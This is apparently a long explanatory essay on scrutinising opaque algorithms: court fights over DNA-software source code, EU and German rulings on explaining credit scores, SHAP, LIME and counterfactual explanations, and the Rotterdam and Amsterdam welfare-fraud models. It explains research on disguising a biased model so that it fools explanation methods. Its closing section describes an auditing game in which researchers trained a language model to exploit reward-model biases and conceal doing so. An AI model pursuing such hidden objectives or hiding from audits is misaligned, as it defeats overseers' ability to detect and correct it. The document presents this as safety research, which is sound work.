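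None of these methods catches a wrong assumption about the case. The ratio of 23.5 in the gun example assumes that the alternative to the suspect is an unrelated stranger. If the alternative is his brother, who has about one chance in three of sharing both alleles, the ratio cannot exceed about 3. Over ten loci, the ratio falls from 52 trillion to less than 60,000, even though the code has no errors. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* describes a 2025 case in which a federal court in New York excluded DNA evidence partly because six relatives had used the same comforter. The court also criticized the limits of the laboratory and the government's failure to give it necessary facts. The government has appealed.

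### What defendants have done with access

In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a murder case, the defence had access to STRmix's code but achieved little with it. The court admitted the evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument (Lemieux, 2025). Adams, a defence expert, booked three days in November 2022 to review one version but could not get it to run, partly because he lacked a licence file. He did not tell the developers or the court, who learned of the problem from his report about eight months later. A second expert, Paul Martin, looked over two versions but examined only parts in detail, because the defence had not hired him to search for bugs. He thought both were professionally written, although the older one lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the memory set aside for them.

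Lemieux gave Adams's opinions little weight, and complained that the defence's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential without completing one. That criticism is fair, but a thorough review would have taken an expert far more than three days, and somebody would have had to pay for it. Adams also said confidentiality terms from earlier cases prevented him from using what he already knew about STRmix. An expert working for a new defendant may therefore have to start again with a program he has already reviewed.

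Most courts still refuse access to TrueAllele's code. New York's highest court did so in 2022, in an opinion by Chief Judge DiFiore. According to Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026), by March 2026 judges had admitted TrueAllele's results more than fifty times after a challenge, and the company had won all nine appeals about the program's reliability.

The latest of these came from the federal appeal court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA. Bove (2026) explains in *United States v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* that the defence had received the algorithm, a log of code changes, and use of a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had also run the data through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar ratios. The court held that this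 was enough to test the software and refused to authorize a "fishing expedition" through the code.

The best reason to trust the result in Anderson's case is that six programs agreed, since they are unlikely to share the same coding error. Bove also had a good reply to the demand for code. One of Anderson's experts had reviewed it in Ellis, yet he identified no specific fault, and the defence never asked for permission to use what he had seen. But Bove described source code as simply an implementation of an algorithm that the defence already had. That is too reassuring, because New York's laboratory had published its method too, and its program, FST, did something different.

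Bove also disagreed with the New Jersey judges in Pickett about whose acceptance matters. They thought computer scientists' acceptance should count, while he counted only that of forensic DNA specialists. But the federal decision concerned when a judge may admit expert evidence and did not review the subpoena in Ellis. A defendant in New Jersey can still ask a state court for TrueAllele's code by showing a specific need under Pickett. In a federal court there, he would need another way to get it, such as a subpoena like the one in Ellis.

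## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: a right to an explanation when the formula is secret

The defendants in Pickett and Ellis asked for source code, but European Union law gives people a right to an explanation from the company that keeps the code. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment firm, had scored her automatically and found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the firm gave CK, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

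The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has special rules for decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. That person can normally contest the decision, and can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to provide this information. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

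Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the firm in October 2019, and the ruling became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it thought the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, so Vienna's administrative court had to work out exactly what the firm must tell her. It appointed an expert and in 2022 asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

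### What the court's expert asked for

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment that answered Vienna's questions, lists the minimum that the expert thought CK should receive:

- the personal data about her that the firm had used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind her score
- the value that the firm gave her for each factor
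- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value

The last item would show her, for example, that everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same points for age. With all four, a specialist could recalculate her score, which nobody could do for Glenn Rodríguez when he found the mistake on his COMPAS answer sheet.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the information was true. The firm would therefore have to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Without such a list, the firm could give her a formula that fitted her score but that it had never used for anyone else. But this check requires other people's data, which the GDPR also protects. Houston's teachers had a similar problem with their pupils' test results.

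### What the judges required instead

The judges held on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for the person to understand which of her data the firm used and why they led to the result, so that she can contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets that standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result.

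The judges said that merely communicating a complex formula is not enough, so a firm cannot answer a customer by just sending 8,000 numbers. A formula can still help the people it affects. A short table of points can be both the formula and a good explanation of it, and even a complicated formula is useful to a customer's adviser. The expert had asked for the formula so that the score could be checked, while the judges were mainly concerned with whether CK could understand it.

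The judgment deals with complexity and secrecy separately. A firm must explain its result intelligibly, however complex the calculation. If the firm objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges ruled that a country cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance.

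A firm therefore cannot keep its model secret on the ground that nobody would understand it, or avoid review by calling it a trade secret. In Flores, the other side's lawyers and their expert read the secret material. Here the first reader is a neutral official with a legal duty of confidentiality, so disclosure should worry a company less than disclosure to Cynthia Rudin worried Northpointe. But the official may lack the expertise to assess the material, as the lawyers did. The Vienna court needed an expert even to determine what information CK should receive.

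The Court of Justice of the European Union also addressed the mismatch between CK's good score and the phone operator's decision to refuse her. If the firm had never sent her the profile it made for the operator, she had a right to see it. If the two results really differed, the firm had to explain how it had reached the one that led to the refusal.

But the Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. It warned that the right would otherwise be useless, since any firm could provide false information. The Court of Justice did not require this. It noted that she could check her personal data under another part of the GDPR, so she can find out if the firm has the wrong date of birth for her. But the ruling gives her no way to find out whether the firm used that date as it describes.

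### How courts and regulators have applied the ruling

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reacted within two weeks. In a circular to the financial services trade body, it warned credit-scoring firms that a general description of their methods would probably not be enough and that an explanation must address the individual case. Firms that claim a trade secret may have to show it to the authority. The authority also reminded firms that it can fine them for failing to explain or cooperate.

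Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since made the right harder to use. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the scoring firm for information. The data protection authority and a lower court both thought he was owed an explanation, since a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. In June 2026, more than five years after his request, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's ruling and left open whether he had a right to an explanation. It found that the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about him based on the score, and that the possibility of such a decision was not enough.

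In Germany the dispute concerns SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. It holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. According to Blasek's (2025) lecture slides on credit scoring, people could expect SCHUFA to give them scores, a good deal of general information and a rough idea of the method, such as "logistic regression", but not which facts counted or how much. The EU rulings did not change this quickly. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) complained that German civil courts had mostly carried on with "business as usual" and had found new arguments for their old position.

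*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of four SCHUFA cases that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided on 21 October 2026. SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of every score about him that it had given its customers over twelve months, with ratings from "++" downwards for types of data such as past payment problems. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in answers to the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter.

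The court held that this kind of letter is not enough if such a score has really decided whether someone gets a contract. SCHUFA must explain how it rates each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It must also explain obvious discrepancies, such as the tenfold difference in the man's scores. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges rejected the bureau's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm.

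SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The lower court in Dresden had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, as its Austrian counterpart had, and Dresden must now hear the cases again. But the claimants do not have to produce a bank's internal papers. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, the court will presume that the score was the main reason unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on this. Pfitzer counts six higher regional courts that had been stricter.

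The lawyer Beata Hubrig welcomes this presumption, but she objects in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) that people can now look inside the scoring system only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it. She would let citizens question such systems before being excluded. Her criticism seems right as a matter of oversight, because someone who could see that SCHUFA had weighed something strangely could challenge it before applying for a mortgage. The GDPR leaves some room for a broader right, since it requires the information "at least" where there is an automated decision. CK's case did not test this, because the phone operator had already refused her.

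The Federal Court of Justice also found that the GDPR gives people no right to information about how scientifically reliable a score is. SCHUFA began using a new score with twelve criteria in March 2026, and a new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November, so people who request an explanation today are asking about a different model under partly different law.

### How software explains a score after the fact

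A firm with a simple points table can explain a score by pointing to the relevant lines. A firm with hundreds of decision trees will probably use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Two common kinds are feature attributions, which divide a result among the facts that went into it, and counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have produced a different result.

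Take an invented model that considers only two facts, whether an applicant has moved in the past year and whether she has missed a payment. It produces these scores, and the firm refuses anyone below 55:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Has not moved | 70 | 60 |
| Has moved | 50 | 30 |

An applicant who has neither moved nor missed a payment scores 70, and one who has done both scores 30. How much of the 40-point difference is due to the move depends on which fact we add first. If we add the move first, it lowers the score by 20 points and the missed payment lowers it by another 20. If we add the missed payment first, it lowers the score by 10 points and the move lowers it by another 30. The order matters because the two facts lower the score by 40 points together, but their separate effects add up to only 30.

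Shapley values, which come from game theory, settle this by averaging each fact's effect over every possible order. The move gets (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25 points and the missed payment gets (20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 15, which add up to 40. SHAP, a popular explanation method, is based on this idea. With 20 facts there are more than two quintillion orders, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

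LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies more like the real record count for more. If LIME counted all four cells of the table equally, it would also give 25 and 15. The more the copies closest to her record count, the nearer its answer gets to 30 and 20. Neither answer is a mistake, but a customer who receives one will not know that the other was available.

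Software finds a counterfactual through reruns like those in the heating example, looking for the smallest change that gets the applicant over the cut-off. If she had not missed a payment, she would have scored 50 and the firm would still have refused her. If she had not moved, she would have scored 60 and got the contract. So the firm could write, "You would have been accepted if you had lived at your address for more than a year." The judges suggested this kind of explanation for CK, and it is much easier to use than a formula.

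It also leaves the firm a lot of choice about what to disclose. Suppose the model had a third input, the applicant's sex, and that changing it would also lift her score above 55. The firm could still mention only the address. Its letter would be true, and she would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

### Innocent explanations for a biased model

A firm willing to deceive can go further. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on artificial records, many of them odd combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to hide a biased model in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

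In one experiment, researchers used the COMPAS data from Broward County to build two models, one that predicted reoffending from race alone and a harmless one that relied on features unrelated to race. They then trained a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that the explanation methods create. The system used the racist model for real people and the harmless model whenever it detected an artificial record. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked the same way, with software that reduced emissions when it detected a test.

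To measure the disguise's effect, the researchers counted how often each feature appeared among the three most important in the explanations. Race ranked first for the undisguised model. Once they added the disguise, LIME's explanations pointed to the harmless features, although race still decided the predictions for nearly all real defendants. The disguise was less effective against SHAP.

Other researchers have tried to repair the methods. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and tested combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which detected the hidden bias considerably better than either method alone. Another approach is to make the artificial records more realistic, so that a detector has more trouble telling them from real ones. These defences help against the original trick, but a firm that knows which method an auditor will use can design its model to hide bias from that method.

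Later attacks also work without a detector. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), Gabriel Laberge and colleagues left the model alone and manipulated the group of people that SHAP compares someone with. With the scores in the table above, comparing the refused applicant with people who have also moved lowers the starting score from 70 to 50. The arithmetic is still correct, but the explanation now attributes all 20 points of the difference to the missed payment and none to the move.

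Counterfactuals are vulnerable too. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by Slack and three colleagues, describes models for which the usual search for counterfactuals finds equally demanding changes for two groups. Members of one group can nevertheless get a favourable decision with much less effort after a slight adjustment to their data. An auditor who ran only the usual search would think the model treated both groups alike.

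All of these researchers built their deceptive models to show that the deception was possible, so their results don't measure how often firms do it. The mismatch in CK's case also doesn't prove that Dun & Bradstreet deceived her, because credit bureaus often calculate several scores for one person. Blasek's slides show SCHUFA giving someone separate scores for banks, mail-order companies and shops, and CK may likewise have received a general score while the phone operator received another. But she could not have told from the letter she got whether the mismatch was an innocent mix-up or the explanation was false.

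### Who can check the explanation

An explanation of a secret model needs verification by someone who has access to the model and is independent of the firm. The firm controls both the model and the explanation. A customer can check whether the explanation is clear and fits her own result, but a skilful false explanation would pass both tests. Giving a false explanation is riskier when the model is public, because anyone can run the model and compare.

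The confidential review that the EU judges ordered could provide this, although they designed it to let the authority or court decide how much of the protected information to pass on. They also required firms to explain the procedure "actually applied", and an authority can hardly enforce that without comparing the explanation with the model. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work.

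In CK's case, a specialist working for the authority could first run the model on her data and check whether it produced the score the phone operator received. If the firm had told her that a longer stay at her address would have changed the result, he could change that one fact and run the model again. To look for hidden bias, he should use real applicants' records, because a system like Slack's appears unbiased on artificial ones. He could compare similar men and women, or change only the recorded sex in a real file. He should also choose the comparison group for any attributions himself.

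As with BOSCO's code, he would still have to check that the firm had given him the version it really uses. The list of scores that the Vienna expert requested would help a great deal, because a model that reproduces a year of scores the firm has already sent to its customers is probably the right one. The authority could collect some of those scores directly from banks and phone companies, so that the firm could not tailor the list, and CK would never need to see anyone else's data.

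An investigation like this is too expensive to repeat for every €10 phone contract. But a credit bureau uses the same model for many people, so an authority could examine each version of the model once and rely on its findings in later complaints. It would then have to check only the customer's data and the explanation she received.

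## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: welfare-fraud models opened to outside inspection

EU law allows confidential checks of credit scores, in which only officials, judges and their specialists see the model. Rotterdam and Amsterdam went much further and let journalists examine the models they had built to help decide whose welfare benefits to investigate. The two cities are therefore a good test of which problems remain once an agency gives up most of its secrecy. The Dutch state, by contrast, had kept a national system called SyRI closed to outside inspection.

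### SyRI: a "simple" model that the court could not see

SyRI linked records from tax authorities, benefit agencies and municipalities to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. A coalition of civil-rights groups sued the state in 2018. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records what little the state would reveal about the method. The software gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and ignored anyone whose total fell below a cut-off. One possible sign was claiming welfare as a single person but a healthcare allowance as a married couple.

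The state called SyRI's model a "simple decision tree" and denied that it learned from data. The claimants suspected that it used deep learning, which produces models that are much harder to read. The judges could not tell who was right, because the state withheld the model and its warning signs, arguing that citizens would adapt their behaviour. They accepted the state's assurance that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but they could not check how the tree worked or whether it was biased against poor people or immigrants. The state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it had labelled as problem districts.

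In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify the system. Like the judge in Houston, it struck down the policy but left the model secret, refusing to order the state to show it to the claimants. If the state had described SyRI accurately, secrecy was the only real obstacle to oversight, and a specialist could have checked the list of points fairly quickly.

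### How journalists got Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to estimate how likely each person was to be breaking the rules and rank them accordingly. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home, going through their laundry and counting toothbrushes, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom.

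Lighthouse had asked governments across Europe for models of this kind. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its code. It first sent the code used to train the model, the list of inputs and its own evaluations. Over the following year it also sent the trained model, as a file the journalists could run.

For privacy reasons, Rotterdam refused to release the training data, the records the software had derived its rules from. It sent charts summarizing each input instead. When the journalists looked at the code behind the charts, they found the real records, without names or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. They kept the records for their analysis and decided to delete them after publication.

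The process took nearly two years. Feathers (2023) comments in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming. Rotterdam deserves credit for releasing the model, but some of the most damaging findings came from data it had released by mistake.

### Five hundred trees and 315 inputs

Like the invented heating model, Rotterdam's model adds up numbers from 500 decision trees. Each tree has at most nine questions, so the model has at most 4,500 questions and 5,000 numbers. That is fewer than in the heating model, but the questions draw on 315 inputs instead of 20.

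The software built the trees by gradient boosting, which adds one tree at a time to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of the people in the training data had broken a rule, and that the figure was 60% for people under 30 and 45% for older people. The software starts by giving everyone a risk of 50%. The first tree can then split people by age, adding ten percentage points for those under 30 and subtracting five for the rest. The second tree corrects only the errors that remain. If 66% of parents under 30 had broken a rule, it can split people by age and whether they have children, and add another six points for those young parents.

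The 300th tree corrects the small errors left by the first 299, so it means little by itself. Boosting software also usually applies only a fraction of each tree's correction, which spreads a single pattern over many trees.

As in the heating model, the same answer can raise one person's score and lower another's. For example, a decision tree that first splits people by sex may then use data about children for women but Dutch language skills for men.

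### Running invented people through the model

The journalists first compared real groups in the training data and found that parents appeared in the top tenth of scores almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. But parents differ from other people in many ways, so this did not show how parenthood itself affected the scores. The journalists therefore made two copies of the data, one in which nobody had children and one in which everybody had one child. When they ran the model on both, parents were over-represented by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the original gap came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships. ProPublica could not run this test on COMPAS because it had access only to the scores, not the model.

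Other changes had larger effects. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone spoke poor Dutch, the model put 2.22 times as many people in the high-risk group as when everyone spoke it well. Listing everyone as female rather than male raised the number by 25%. Listing everyone as a migrant mother rather than a single Dutch man raised it more than fivefold. Rotterdam's model did not use ethnicity as an input, but its roughly 20 inputs about language were a partial proxy for it.

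Such tests need care because some inputs have to change together. For example, a person with two children must also count as a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data. Some of their altered records still described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

They also invented individuals. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which reprints an article by Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED, starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means a higher risk and the city is likely to investigate anyone above 27,000. The journalists then turned him, step by step, into "Sara", a single mother:

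| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

In this table, being female moves Sara up more than twice as many places as money trouble does, but it raises her score slightly less. The places come from a simulated ranking. The journalists did not have every recipient's score, so they drew 30,000 scores at random from a bell-shaped distribution with the average and spread that Rotterdam had given them. Scores in such a distribution are crowded in the middle, where a small increase moves someone past thousands of others. When the places are converted back into scores, money trouble adds about 0.48 standard deviations to Sara's score and being female adds about 0.41.

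The effect of each change on Sara's rank also depends on the order of the changes, just as order mattered when two facts both contributed to a bad credit score. Her final rank does not depend on the order, so it is better evidence than any single step.

### What the opened files revealed

Sara's high rank is harder to defend because the model was not good at finding people who broke the rules. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases. If "more accurate" means that the model's selections were more likely to reveal an irregularity, about 32 of every 100 people it selected had broken a rule. Many of them may have made honest mistakes, since the training data did not distinguish these from fraud.

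Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy chart for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the model found 50% more cases than random selection would. But 68 wrong selections in 100 is a bad result when an investigation can include a search of someone's home.

The files also showed some likely reasons for the poor results. The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. To match the city's welfare population, about 880 of them should have been under 27, but only 52 were. Age nevertheless influenced the scores more than any other input, and being young raised them.

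Caseworkers could also write comments about a person, and the software recorded a 1 for any comment and a 0 for none. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". For about half the people, the native language field contained a 0, and the city did not know what that 0 meant.

People can see what is wrong here from the list of inputs, the code and the data, without understanding the model's 500 trees. This supports Cofone and Strandburg's complaint that complexity is used as a cover for secrecy.

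By the time the journalists published their findings, Rotterdam had already suspended the model. It did so in 2021, after city officials found bias in their own tests and could not remove it. The city accepted the journalists' main findings but declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

### What nobody could explain to Sara

Rotterdam still would not release the outcomes of the earlier investigations, so the journalists could not find out whether the women or migrants whom the model ranked highly had broken the rules more often than other people. Nor could they compare error rates, as ProPublica had done in Broward County. The outcomes would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the city had chosen many of those cases through anonymous tips and checks on particular groups.

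Complexity was the obstacle for a person who wanted to know why she had received her score. An advisory commission that included an ombudsman and an alderman considered what a city could write to her, and *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) contains its two sample letters. If the city used a simple rule, it could write that it had selected her because her age was between A and B and she lived in a certain type of housing. If it used Rotterdam's method, it could only tell her how many decision trees had selected her because of her age and how many because of her housing.

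Even the second letter makes the model sound simpler than it was, because no single tree selects anyone. Each tree adds a number to a person's score, and the same tree may use both age and housing. The commission concluded that residents would find it practically impossible to object. That seems right for objections to how the model reached its result, but too pessimistic for objections to factual errors. If a caseworker had recorded two children too many, the city could correct the record, rerun the model and tell Sara whether it would still have investigated her.

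A post-hoc explanation would not have helped her much. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a standard method to search for input changes that would have given people a better result. Some of the solutions it found changed as many as 70 inputs. Looking for the combined effects of inputs is no easier, since 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs. The researchers also point out that with so many inputs, even a simple weighted sum would be too hard for most recipients to follow.

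They identified five ways the whole system could cause harm and judged that even ideal explanations could reasonably reduce only two of them. For example, the city did not tell people that a model had selected them. The model could also keep selecting someone after investigators had cleared her, even if her circumstances had not changed. The city could solve the first problem by adding a sentence to its letter and greatly reduce the second by limiting repeated investigations, without anyone needing to understand the model's decision trees.

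### Smart Check: a model with 15 inputs

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures. Its caseworkers read each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find nothing wrong in more than half of them. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them.

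They chose an explainable boosting machine. It also adds up many small trees, but in its basic form each tree uses only one input. The software can therefore combine all the trees that use assets, for example, into one curve showing how many points each level of assets adds. The 15 inputs give 15 curves, and an applicant's result is the sum of one value from each.

In an example with invented numbers, an applicant gets +0.30 for having three addresses on file, +0.25 for her assets, −0.05 for an earlier benefit and −0.20 from the other 12 inputs together. A standard formula converts the total, 0.30, to a score of 0.57. Amsterdam's cut-off was 0.56, so the model flags her. If two of the addresses are clerical errors and a single address adds nothing, her total falls to zero and her score to 0.50, and the model no longer flags her. Unlike Sara in Rotterdam, she could check all of this on one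 page.

Amsterdam left sex, nationality and age out of its model, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, and the city provided them immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign that anyone had adjusted them, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

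Amsterdam also described the model in the public Algorithm Register, but this has been less useful. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model assesses applications better than staff do, which the pilot did not support.

### A bias that changed direction

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints an article by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

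In 2022 the city ran the first version on past applications, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But when it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the same results could support a claim of bias against either group. The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

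To do this, it reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. Nationality was not an input, but the model could use facts associated with it, and the new weights weakened the link between those facts and being worth investigating.

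The city then tested the reweighted model on new applications in a pilot in mid-2023. This table shows which groups were more likely to face a wrongful flag at each stage:

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

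In earlier tests the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and it flagged more people. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

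The city had trained the model on data in which over half the cases deserved investigation. This probably made the model's scores too high for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra flags. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and a readable model does not help much. The 15 curves show how many points the model gives an applicant for having three addresses, but not how many of the women who apply in a particular summer will have three addresses and no errors in their forms. To find that out, the city had to use the model on real applicants and check the results.

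Part of the reversal may also have been chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 83 of the women and 68 of the men, a gap of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another 12 months of testing. A longer test could have separated bias from chance, but it would have put real applicants through needless investigations.

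Reweighting also widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong, and it made wrongful flags even more unequal between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem, arguing that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment for, say, migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes.

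### Whether to score applicants at all

Amsterdam had removed most of the secrecy and much of the complexity by publishing a readable model, but its most determined critics objected to the plan itself. The city's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate".

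De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system, but that does not address the council's argument about numbers. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the others will flag 121 people, 97 of them honest. The city could fairly reply that it was looking for errors of every kind, which are more common than fraud, and that caseworkers also flag honest people. But the council was asking whether the benefit justified the burden on applicants, and nobody could determine that from the code or the curves.

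Elected politicians had little say in the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of it only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after officials had worked on it for years. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Her criticism is fair, because although the city consulted widely, it published the details of the model before its elected council had debated whether to have one.

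The commission that studied Rotterdam's model would allow profiling under strict conditions and with simpler methods. It judged each input separately, accepting missed appointments and even age but rejecting postcode, sex, number of children and caseworkers' ratings of assertiveness. Its answer also depended on what happens to the people selected. Poor literacy is an unfair reason to treat someone as a suspect, but it could be a good reason to offer them help with a form. De Zwart suggested going further and building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

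Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city of Amsterdam, had supported Smart Check as a way to investigate only people who warranted investigation. By 2025 he had ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants: "Niente, zero, nada." Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was less comfortable with stopping it. The city would return to relying on caseworkers, who by its measurements wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

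Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always told the city so. Berkers's point is a strong argument that ending the pilot did not end the problem, but it does not show that the city should have continued with a model that did no better. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

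## Auditing a language model with and without its weights

The journalists who examined Rotterdam's model found several faults, but nobody could tell how many they had missed. AI researchers can test whether auditors miss a fault by planting one. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave badly in a particular way, and a second group tries to discover what is wrong with it. The organizers can give some auditors more access than others to the same model, so that the secrecy varies while the complexity stays the same.

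The models in these games are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that several of the games use, has about 70 billion weights. An auditor reading one weight per second would need more than 2,200 years to read them all, and has no list of 315 inputs to start from.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

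The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. AI companies train chat models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models can have biases, giving high scores to things people don't really want, such as flattery. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so. They made up the biases, so no auditor could have known them in advance.

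Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training, which they repeated in a slightly simpler form with Llama:

1. The model learned from invented documents that reward models have 52 biases. According to these documents, reward models favour answers that recommend films, urge people to vote or print numbers with needless decimals.
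2. The researchers trained the model to exploit most of these biases in conversation, but held a few back.
3. They trained it to resist questions meant to expose what it was doing.

The model also exploited the held-back biases, which had appeared only in the documents. It must therefore have learned something more general than a list of habits, roughly "do whatever reward models score highly", which is why the researchers call it an objective. Concealment was part of this objective, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give low scores to any answer that says flaws in training affect a model's behaviour.

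### What the four teams could see

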